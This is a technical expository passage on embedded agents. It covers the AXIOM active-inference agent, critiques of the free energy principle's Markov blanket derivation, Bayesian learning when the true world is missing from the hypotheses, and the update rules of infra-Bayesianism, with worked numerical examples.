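The team built ten games, allowed 10,000 steps in each, and compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which has one. AXIOM had the highest mean score in six games, tied with the better of the other two agents in two, and came last in two, although the paper's text describes it as equal or better in all ten. The table gives mean total rewards over ten runs for five of the games and includes two cut-down versions of AXIOM.

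| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |

Removing information gain raised AXIOM's mean score in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the spread between runs. Removing the merging step lowered its score by about three-quarters in Gold and Hunt. So its fast learning seems to come more from a model made of a few reusable objects and motions than from the exploration rule that distinguishes active inference. The games suit such a model because they consist of single-coloured shapes moving along continuous paths, and the team acknowledges that it designed the model's built-in assumptions by hand.

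The approximation makes learning fast. AXIOM took 18 milliseconds a step to update its model, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning took AXIOM another 252 to 534 milliseconds, and BBF does not plan.

### A boundary inside the world

AXIOM receives video frames and presses buttons, so like Alexei it is a dualistic agent, separate from its environment. Friston's free energy principle is the part of the programme that places the agent inside the world, using a concept from statistics called the Markov blanket.

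Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 in his work on probabilistic networks. A variable's blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, leave nothing more to learn about it from the rest of the network. Bruineberg and colleagues adapt one of Pearl's examples, in which a burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about the movement when a neighbour phones to report the alarm.

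Friston applied the idea to physics. He took equations for an agent and its surroundings and sorted the variables into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. External states act on sensory states, and internal states act on active states. External and internal states affect each other only through the sensory and active states, which form the blanket. For a living cell, the blanket might be the membrane.

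This looks like what Emmy needs. AIXI's input and output channels are part of its definition and have no underlying physics, whereas here they are a pattern in the same equations that govern everything else. In 2013 Friston also argued that if such a system settles into a stable long-run distribution, its internal states move as though they were reducing free energy. He concluded that they "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference". *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) quotes this passage. If that were right, a world model would follow from physics alone.

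### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl and colleagues found two different definitions of a blanket in this literature. One requires that internal and external states have no direct effect on each other, and the other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state. Neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, a linear system with a single variable in each group, internal and external states have no direct effect on each other but remain correlated when the blanket's present state is fixed. This can happen because both still reflect past influences that passed through the blanket, and the blanket's present state does not fully record those influences.

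The step from physics to inference fails even for some systems that satisfy both definitions. Sometimes no belief encoded in the internal states has a free energy that matches the system's motion. Where such a belief does exist, Friston infers in his proof that the gap between it and the exact posterior is zero because the gap's slope is zero. But a zero slope doesn't make the gap zero, and Biehl and colleagues construct cases where it is arbitrarily large. A later version of the theory assumes that certain circulating flows between the groups are absent. Together with the first definition, that assumption implies that sensory states have no direct effect on internal states, which makes it hard to see in what sense they are sensory.

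In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied about the simplest suitable systems, those with linear equations, random noise and weak coupling, and found that the assumptions hold only in a narrow range of cases. In particular, the influences between the groups have to be symmetric, so that the environment affects the senses exactly as strongly as the senses affect the environment. Living things usually depend on asymmetries, as a cell membrane does.

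Their second objection would hold even if blankets were common. The derivation describes the average direction of movement over all the histories that could have led to the present blanket state, but an organism has only one history. In a two-variable example, the real system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. In a simulation with six variables, a quantity that followed the free energy gradient drifted away at random, but the real quantity did not.

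These criticisms don't apply to AXIOM. Biehl and colleagues note that they apply to attempts to derive free-energy minimization from physics, not to agents designed from the start to minimize free energy. For the same reason, the success of such an agent isn't evidence for the free energy principle.

### Replies from Bayesian mechanics

Ramstead and colleagues, including Beren Millidge, the second author of the 2021 critique, answer both papers in *On Bayesian Mechanics*. They advise against continuing to rely on the 2013 derivation and report that newer work reaches the inference result by another route. In the newer versions, the most likely internal state, given the blanket, encodes the belief. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal, which their counterexamples do not refute. They also point out that the blanket alone determines this state, so it is unclear why one should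 attribute the belief to the inside of the system.

Ramstead and colleagues reply that the systems Aguilera and colleagues studied are too small. They describe these systems as one-dimensional edge cases and cite a proof that, for a broad class of random systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches one as the system grows. Most physical systems would count as large, since even a teaspoon of water has about 10²³ molecules. Calling the studied systems one-dimensional is not quite fair, because the critics' equations allow any number of variables in each group. But the theorem does weaken the complaint that blankets are rare.

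It also makes blankets less useful for locating agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, so does the teaspoon of water, and finding one cannot establish where Emmy ends. Ramstead and colleagues accept something close to this. They apply the free energy principle to stones as well as people and say that it cannot separate the living from the non-living.

The objection about averages needs a different answer, and one candidate is a version of the principle that describes whole paths through time without assuming a stable long-run distribution. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, considers the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that the path version restores its explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that the critics found a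 real ambiguity but argue that the critics misread how surprise relates to free energy and how the minima of the two are related.

Ramstead and colleagues also recast the principle as a piece of mathematics, like the principle of stationary action in physics, from which scientists can derive models and test them. On this view, no experiment could refute the principle, but the principle alone gives no reason to think that any particular brain or robot has an accurate model of its world.

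### Whose blanket is it?

Bruineberg and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the word "blanket". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a scientist's model that helps with calculation, whereas a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not show that Friston blankets exist. The researchers argue that anyone who claims the boundary is real must add philosophical premises that the mathematics does not contain.

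*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) calls the distinction helpful but proposes replacing the sharp split with a continuum between the two readings. Ramstead and colleagues answer that the principle is a scientist's model of the particular systems that themselves behave like models.

Neither reading explains what sets the boundary between an embedded agent and its world. If the blanket belongs to the scientist's model, then the scientist has drawn the boundary, much as AIXI's designer does. If the blanket is physical, researchers still have to explain why one of the many blankets in a large system is the edge of the agent, and what happens when the agent grows, swaps parts or breaks.

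### What Emmy would gain

Variational inference helps Emmy most with her limited time and memory. It replaces a sum that is too large for her to compute with a bound that she can improve for as long as she likes. She cannot judge from the bound how good her belief is, because she sees only the total of the surprise and the gap. A free energy of 1.05 bits could be almost all surprise or almost all gap, and separating the two requires p(y), which she was trying to avoid computing. Finding a good approximation can itself be very hard.

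The Markov blanket partly describes Emmy's place in the world, but from the viewpoint of an outsider who can see both sides of it. The beliefs inside the blanket are about external states and leave out the system that holds them. Emmy would still need a way to predict her own future choices, or to predict another agent that was predicting her.

As under Bayes' rule, the agent may not know what her own hypotheses imply, because calculating the free energy F requires the joint probability of each hidden state and the observation, which she may not have worked out.

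She also has the same problem as the coin machine when the truth is missing from her model. The machine calculates its posterior exactly, so its gap is zero, but that does not help when the coin's real bias is not on its list. Minimizing free energy brings an agent closer to the Bayesian answer for the model it has. AXIOM can enlarge its model as it plays, which is a real advantage over a fixed list, but it can add only objects, types, motions and interactions of the kinds its designers chose.

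## What Bayesian agents do when the true world is not among their hypotheses

Bayes' rule still gives an answer when every hypothesis is false, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. Some gain weight at the expense of the rest, and the weights still add up to one. Statisticians have studied this situation since the 1960s, because almost every model they use is wrong in some respect. Sometimes the agent ends up with a useful approximation. In other cases its forecasts never settle, or they settle and it still acts badly.

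### The closest wrong hypothesis

If the observations are independent draws from one source, and some technical conditions hold, posterior weight concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, credits this result to a 1966 paper by Robert Berk and later work. The divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how many bits worse the hypothesis's logarithmic score is than the true distribution's, on average per observation.

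This explains why the coin machine's weight gathers on 1/2 when the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.395 bits for the hypothesis of 1/4, 0.029 for 1/2 and 0.078 for 3/4. On average, each toss therefore moves the odds between 1/2 and 3/4 by 0.049 bits in favour of 1/2, so the odds double about every 20 tosses. After a few thousand tosses the machine puts almost all its weight on 1/2, which is false, and more data tends to increase that weight.

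The "closest" hypothesis in this sense need not be the most useful. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the only hypotheses are "always heads" and "fair". The first tail permanently rules out "always heads", and the agent then gives even odds on heads, although heads nearly always comes up. Jewson explains that a single outlier can change the conclusion because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to what happened approaches zero.

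There may also be no single closest hypothesis. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* considers an agent that is sure a coin is biased one way or the other when it is fair. Suppose the agent's two hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.8, with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 100 or more about a third of the time. In those cases, the agent favours one of two equally bad hypotheses by at least 10⁶⁰ to 1.

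### Alternation and doubling blocks

Now suppose the coin alternates tails, heads, tails, heads forever. Putnam's argument against Laplace's rule of succession produces this sequence, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay by Brittany Gelb that introduces infra-Bayesianism, uses the same sequence and rule. A Bayesian agent follows Laplace's rule if it believes the coin has a fixed bias and starts with all biases equally likely. Its forecast converges to 1/2, which is the best that any fixed bias can do on this sequence.

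Gelb treats this as the harmless case, and it is harmless for someone who wants to know the long-run share of heads. But the coin machine, which predicts heads on a tie, gets every prediction wrong, while random guessing would be right half the time. When the counts are level, the machine predicts heads and the result is tails. Tails is then ahead, so it predicts tails and the result is heads.

In Gelb's bad case, the coin gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, with each block twice as long as the one before. After seven flips there have been five heads, so Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After 15 flips there have been ten tails, so the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, just before 16 heads.

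The agent's forecasts never improve. At the end of each block, it gives a probability close to 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next block, and it needs about a third of that block to return to even odds. Berk's result does not apply, because the share of heads never settles and no fixed bias stays closest. The agent also becomes confident in each temporary estimate. After 1,023 flips, it estimates the coin's bias at 0.334, with a standard deviation of 0.015. By flip 2,047, its estimate is 0.667, more than 20 of those standard deviations away.

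Calling the likelier side does better here than on the alternating coin, since about two-thirds of the calls are right by the end of a long block. But over the first 1,023 flips, the coin machine still makes 346 wrong calls, while a better model, which calls heads first and then repeats the last result, makes nine.

### Low regret and a bad policy

Besides making bad forecasts and decisions based on them, a learner can choose the worse action forever when the true world is outside its hypothesis class, even if it has an excellent guarantee for every hypothesis in the class.

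In one example, an agent always loses one point for taking action Y and none for taking action X. After each action it observes a 0 or a 1. Its hypotheses are all bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the action just taken. One possible policy is to play Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, and to switch permanently to X the first time they don't.

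In any bandit, the pattern soon breaks. If Y produces a 1 with probability p, the chance that the pattern lasts 2n steps is [p(1 − p)]ⁿ, which is at most 1 in 4ⁿ. The policy's expected total loss is less than 2.2 points, however long the game lasts, so its average regret goes to zero on every bandit. But if the world produces 010101 forever, the policy loses a point at every step.

Enlarging the hypothesis class can prevent failure on 010101 but still allow failure on other sequences. If the class includes every environment with finitely many hidden states, one of them produces 010101 exactly, and a policy that failed on that pattern would have high regret there. The policy could still fail on a sequence with a 1 at each position not divisible by any square number above 1 and a 0 elsewhere. This sequence follows a simple rule, but every finite-state hypothesis gives its first n symbols a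 probability that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Putnam's diagonal argument extends this to any computable Bayesian mixture. It gives a computable sequence on which the mixture's log loss is at least one bit per step, so the mixture assigns the first n symbols a probability of at most 2^(−n). A policy that loses one point at each step along that sequence, and nowhere else, therefore has an expected loss of at most two points under the mixture. Under a single hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/100, the expected loss is at most 200 points, which is negligible in a long enough game.

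Nobody would deliberately build such a policy, because the best policy for a prior over these bandits always plays X, which is better than Y under every hypothesis. But the best policy is usually too hard to compute, and researchers can mostly prove only that practical algorithms have low regret. The example shows that low regret alone does not rule out absurd behaviour when the true world is outside the hypothesis class.

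Choosing the best policy for a prior doesn't fully protect an agent either. Suppose the agent thinks its actions may affect later rewards. In a world outside its class, its observations could spell out a promise of future reward for playing Y. When that reward failed to arrive, they could spell out another promise with a later deadline. If its prior strongly favoured worlds where such promises are kept, the agent would keep giving up reward to play Y. That prior is contrived, and a natural one may do better. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that if every second bit of a sequence is 0, a normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict those bits, even when the others follow no computable pattern.

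### Data points that were too easy

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows a bad outcome in ordinary curve fitting, with independent data and a good approximation among the hypotheses, although Berk's result might suggest that bad outcomes require an unusual world.

In the simplest version, a fair coin decides how each data point arises. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1 and the output is noise centred on zero. On tails, both input and output are exactly zero. The agent considers polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and assumes the same amount of noise at every input, which is false because about half the points have no noise. The hypothesis closest to the truth is still a flat line at zero. It also gives the best predictions of the output and belongs to the simplest model the agent considers.

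Standard Bayesian updating nevertheless shifted weight to complicated curves that predicted badly. In the main experiments, which used up to 50 random input variables in place of polynomials, its squared error was about three times the best achievable until around 100 observations. With up to 100 variables, it took much longer to recover. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave every observation the same noise level, so that the model was correct, updating worked very well and the extra variables did no harm. They infer from their experiments that with unlimited variables the agent might never recover. The experiments don't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved such a failure for a more artificial classification problem.

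This happens because a mixture of many complicated curves can come close to having little noise at zero and more elsewhere, which no single hypothesis can do. The mixture therefore gives very high probability to the easy points, and gains more logarithmic score there than it loses by being wrong about the others. At about 90 observations, the mixture outscored the best single hypothesis by a margin that the agent's prior had given a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. An agent could use such an event as a warning that its model is wrong.

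### Updating more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to temper the update, by raising the probability of the evidence to a power η before multiplying it by the prior:

new weight of h ∝ P(h) × P(e | h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. In the coin machine's first update, one head raised the forecast from 0.5 to 0.5625. With η = 1/2 it would have risen only to about 0.533.

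Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. It scores each value by how well the agent would have predicted, on average, if it had drawn a single hypothesis according to its current weights and used only that one. This removes the advantage of mixing hypotheses, so a value of η scores well only if it puts weight on hypotheses that predict well on their own. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many observations as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing η failed.

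Tempering cannot add a missing hypothesis. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) finds that when tempered and ordinary updating both converge, they put their weight on the same hypotheses, even under misspecification. With any fixed η above zero, Laplace's agent still settles on 1/2 for the alternating coin, and its forecast on the doubling blocks keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

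The choice of η is also unsettled. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression in which the model left out one of three relevant variables. With SafeBayes, η became roughly constant as the data grew. With a method based on Bayesian cross-validation, which tests forecasts on held-out points, η shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of observations. Shrinking η at that rate keeps the agent's uncertainty from shrinking as data accumulate. Another proposal is to pick the η at which data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this test cannot distinguish one η from another in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise.

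### Competing with the best of a bad list

Even in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the Bayesian mixture's total logarithmic score was guaranteed never to be much worse than that of the best hypothesis on the list. The coin machine's two-bit limit came from the same guarantee. In agnostic learning, which Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie named in the early 1990s, the learner aims for this kind of guarantee. It does not assume that any of its hypotheses is true, and tries only to do almost as well as the best of them.

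A learner generally needs more data when it can't assume that one of its hypotheses is true. Suppose it has a million rules for sorting objects into two kinds and wants to be 99 per cent sure of choosing a good one. If some rule is perfect, about 1,850 independent examples are enough to find one with an error rate below 1 per cent. If none is perfect, the standard bound gives about 380,000 examples as enough to find a rule whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best rule's.

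Learning can also take more computing time when none of the hypotheses is true. When a flat boundary separates two kinds of points perfectly, a computer can find one quickly. But Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that if the best flat boundary gets 99 per cent of the points right, finding one that gets even 51 per cent right is NP-hard in general. Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

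The best hypothesis may still predict badly. On the alternating coin, a learner that does as well as the best fixed bias loses one bit on every toss. The guarantee also depends on which loss the learner uses, since the mixture that scored well on log loss had three times the necessary squared error.

Regret, as usually measured, can be a misleading benchmark for an agent whose actions affect its environment. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. An agent that always defects has zero regret, because defecting was the best reply to every move the opponent actually made. But it earns only about 1 point per round, while always cooperating would have earned 3.

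A stricter benchmark would account for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. But no learner can always do well on it, because the first move may decide all later rewards before the agent has any way to learn which move is right.

### Adding hypotheses later

A human forecaster who watched the alternating coin would soon think of a new hypothesis, but a standard Bayesian agent cannot adopt one, because any hypothesis missing from its list has probability zero and updating never changes that. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesian agent that sets aside some prior probability for hypotheses nobody has yet formulated. When a new hypothesis is formulated, the agent gives it part of this reserve and works out how well that hypothesis would have predicted the past data.

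If a Bayesian agent adds only finitely many new hypotheses over time, it is an ordinary Bayesian again after the last addition, and it converges if the truth is on its list (de Heide 2021, *Bayesian learning*). If new hypotheses never stop arriving, it can fail to converge even after it has added the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, construct an example in which the agent already has the true hypothesis that a coin is fair, but new hypotheses keep arriving that fit all past tosses perfectly and make a biased forecast of the next one.

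A new hypothesis that fits the past data perfectly can overtake older ones even if its prior is tiny. Suppose the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, and after 20 tosses the agent adds a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,000 that assigns probability one to the tosses already seen. The fair-coin hypothesis assigned those tosses a probability of about one in a million, so the new hypothesis starts out ahead by about 2,000 to 1. The next tosses soon refute it, but by then another may have replaced it.

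Sterkenburg and de Heide's fix is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data the agent has already seen. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did, so its initial weight equals its prior. They prove that if the true hypothesis is ever among those the agent considers, the agent's forecasts of the next observation then converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Whether its forecasts of the whole future also converge is an open question. The rule only modestly delays the agent's acceptance of a good hypothesis that arrives late. Suppose an agent has settled on a probability of 1/2 for each coin flip, and someone proposes that the flips strictly alternate. If the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/1,000 and the flips keep alternating, its weight matches that of all the other hypotheses combined after ten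 more flips.

The proof does not cover when to look for new hypotheses or where they come from. It also helps only if someone eventually formulates the true hypothesis, which Emmy, the embedded agent, may never be able to do.

### Does a complex world block learning?

Gelb's essay argues that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own, a limit it calls irreflexivity. This excludes any world containing the agent from its hypotheses, as it does for AIXI. It also means that two agents cannot both have perfect models of each other. Vanessa Kosoy, who started the infra-Bayesian programme, describes ordinary Bayesian agents as dogmatically certain that the world has low computational complexity, because all their hypotheses do.

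A commenter on the essay doubts that a learner must be able to simulate the truth. In the commenter's example, an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The number is the size of either the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other, or the largest independent set, a group in which no two are joined. Computing either number is NP-hard, so an efficient learner cannot run its own hypotheses on large graphs. But it can find the right hypothesis by asking for the number assigned to a single graph of n points with every pair joined, for which the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class of hypotheses as a whole, not on how hard each one is to compute.

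The reply accepts the example but argues that it is mostly immaterial, for two reasons. First, outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Second, a useful class must be one that people could write down without already knowing nearly everything about the universe, and it is extremely implausible that such a class would both be feasible to learn and contain an exact description of the real world.

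The commenter is right about the logic, but after its one question the learner knows which rule is true and still cannot work out the number for most large graphs. It is then like Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which knows the true physics but can work out only roughly what follows. The reply also makes the broader claim that realizability is out of reach in practice. This is a judgement about which hypothesis classes people could build, and neither side offers a theorem to settle it.

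## Infra-Bayesianism: sets of probability distributions in place of one

An agent that cannot describe the whole world exactly may still be able to describe part of it that way. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and action based on such partial descriptions. Each hypothesis fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest open, and the agent plans as if the open part will turn out as badly as the hypothesis allows. Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing online as Diffractor and Vanessa, set out the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

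### Half a description of a sequence

In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy gave the example of a hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is 0, with no claim about the odd-numbered bits. No single probability distribution can express this, because a distribution must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. The hypothesis is therefore the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. In some of these distributions the odd-numbered bits are fair coin tosses, and in others they follow a pattern that no computer could produce.

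Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, with definite forecasts for the odd bits. An agent can use only forecasts it can compute, and for any such forecasts, Putnam's diagonal construction gives odd bits on which they keep failing. An agent that keeps the whole set avoids this problem because it makes no forecast of the odd bits.

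An infra-Bayesian agent has many such sets and gives each a prior weight. In another set, the even bits might all be 1, or be the binary digits of pi. The agent shifts weight between the sets as evidence comes in, much as the coin machine did between its three biases. This weakens the realizability condition, because the true world only has to belong to one of the sets. Regret bounds describe how quickly the agent can then exploit what it has learned, and researchers have to prove them for each class of hypotheses.

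### Credal sets and lower expectations

Using a set of distributions is older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two books on imprecise probability. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) represented a state of belief by a set of probability functions, and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the subject one of its standard foundations. Uncertainty that cannot be reduced to one distribution is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

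Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and we know only that at most 25 are red. The chance of drawing red may be anything from 0 to 0.25. The distributions in that range form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. It is closed because it includes its endpoints, and convex because it includes every mixture of its members. A set combining the ranges from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1 would not be convex, because an equal mixture of 0.25 and 0.75 is 0.5, which is in neither range.

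The lower expectation of a bet is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. If p is the chance of red, a bet that wins 1 on black and loses 2 on red has an expected value of 1 − 3p. This is smallest when p is 0.25, so the lower expectation is 0.25. The reverse bet has an expected value of 3p − 1 and a lower expectation of −1. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, so it takes the first bet and refuses the reverse. Making the set convex by adding mixtures doesn't change these values, because the expected value of a mixture lies between those of its components.

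Hedging can raise the lower expectation. If an agent knows nothing about the urn, a bet that pays 1 on red has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet that pays 1 on black, but holding half of each bet guarantees a payoff of 0.5. Under a single distribution, the combined bet would be worth the average of the two.

Kosoy told Filan that she had read little of this literature when she had the idea. She said the main novelty was the connection to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. She and Appel also changed the sets because they needed a better way to update them.

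### A questioner who knows the answers

Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to show what a set of probability distributions can do that a single distribution cannot. The bet involves two yes-or-no questions, A and B, whose four combinations of answers are equally likely. A questioner called Omega, who knows the answers and can predict the bets, asks one of the two questions. The bettor may bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

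Bob, a Bayesian, gives himself a 50% chance of answering either question correctly. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and takes the bet. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would have answered both correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so his average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round.

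Suspicion alone would not make Bob decline. If he holds a single probability distribution over the answers and Omega's choice, and it does not depend on how he bets, then once Omega has asked a question, he must give one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on that answer has an expected gain of at least five cents. If Bob notices that yes keeps losing and switches to no, Omega switches too. Gelb points out that Bob could escape only by giving up the ordinary assumption that his bet does not influence the real answer.

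Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set containing every distribution in which the four combinations are equally likely, whatever rule Omega follows in choosing a question. Suppose she plans to bet yes on either question. The set includes this distribution:

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Probability | Omega asks | Ingrid's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | A | +1.10 |
| yes | no | 1/4 | B | −1 |
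| no | yes | 1/4 | A | −1 |
| no | no | 1/4 | A | −1 |

The expected value is −0.475, and every other betting plan loses on average under at least one distribution in the set. Declining is worth zero under every distribution, so Ingrid declines.

Gelb calls Bob's situation a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss, though Bob's loss is certain only in the long run, since he wins one round in four. He could do better than Ingrid by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee and betting on whatever it shows. He would then win half the time and actually earn five cents a round. But Bob's beliefs give him no reason to toss the coin, because under a single distribution a random choice between plans is never worth more than the best plan. Ingrid would toss it if her hypotheses included a coin that Omega could not predict. Diffractor and Vanessa treat the agent's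 source of randomness as part of the environment, because a physical agent's coin might be biased or open to inspection.

### A plan that breaks on the way

Ingrid made one decision, but an agent that acts repeatedly also has to update. Diffractor and Vanessa use an example to show how applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set, the obvious method, can fail. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

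| Plan | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so updating each one separately leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

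This indifference becomes a reversed preference if saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan. Its lower expectation is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for naming the side that came up. But once the agent sees heads and updates separately, the lower expectation is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so it abandons its plan.

The agent has forgotten what it stood to earn if the coin had landed tails. Its plan to say "tails" in that case was worth 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it needed to do well on heads in REVERSE HEADS. An update that keeps the agent to its original plan is dynamically consistent. It is debatable whether an old plan should bind the later self. Kosoy argues that it should, because the guarantees researchers want to prove are stated from the standpoint of the prior, and a learner that abandons its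 plan can lose them.

### A scale and an offset

The repair is to attach two numbers to each distribution in the set. Aryal and colleagues give a version for finite problems, in which a member is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is an ordinary distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset, and neither number is negative. For a reward function f, the member's value is

λ × E_μ[f] + b

and the lower expectation is the smallest value that any member gives. A set of such pairs is an infradistribution if it meets some technical conditions, including that a constant reward of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. A credal set is the simple case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

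When evidence rules out some branches of the future, the agent updates in two steps.

1. In each member, multiply the scale by the probability that μ gave to the evidence, and keep only the part of μ that agrees with the evidence. Add to the offset the expected reward from the excluded branches, multiplied by the old scale.
2. Subtract the smallest offset from every offset. Then divide all scales and offsets by the gap between the lower expectations of constant rewards of 1 and 0, so that these are 1 and 0 again.

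In the coin example, suppose the agent would have said "tails" on tails, and the coin lands heads. The first step gives these numbers:

| | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Offset | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | |
| Value of saying "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of saying "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

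These values match the two corresponding plans in the earlier table, so the agent still says "tails". For the second step, the smallest offset is 0.25. A constant reward of 1 is worth 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the gap between the lower value and the smallest offset is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. COPY ends with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. The lower expectations become 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so their order is unchanged.

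With only one distribution in the set, the procedure is Bayes' rule. If COPY were the only member, the first step would again give a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 leaves a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, which is the ordinary conditional distribution. In general, for evidence e,

[P(e) × E(f | e) + b − b] / P(e) = E(f | e)

The offset cancels because it adds the same amount to every choice. In a larger set the offsets usually differ, so subtracting the smallest cannot remove them all.

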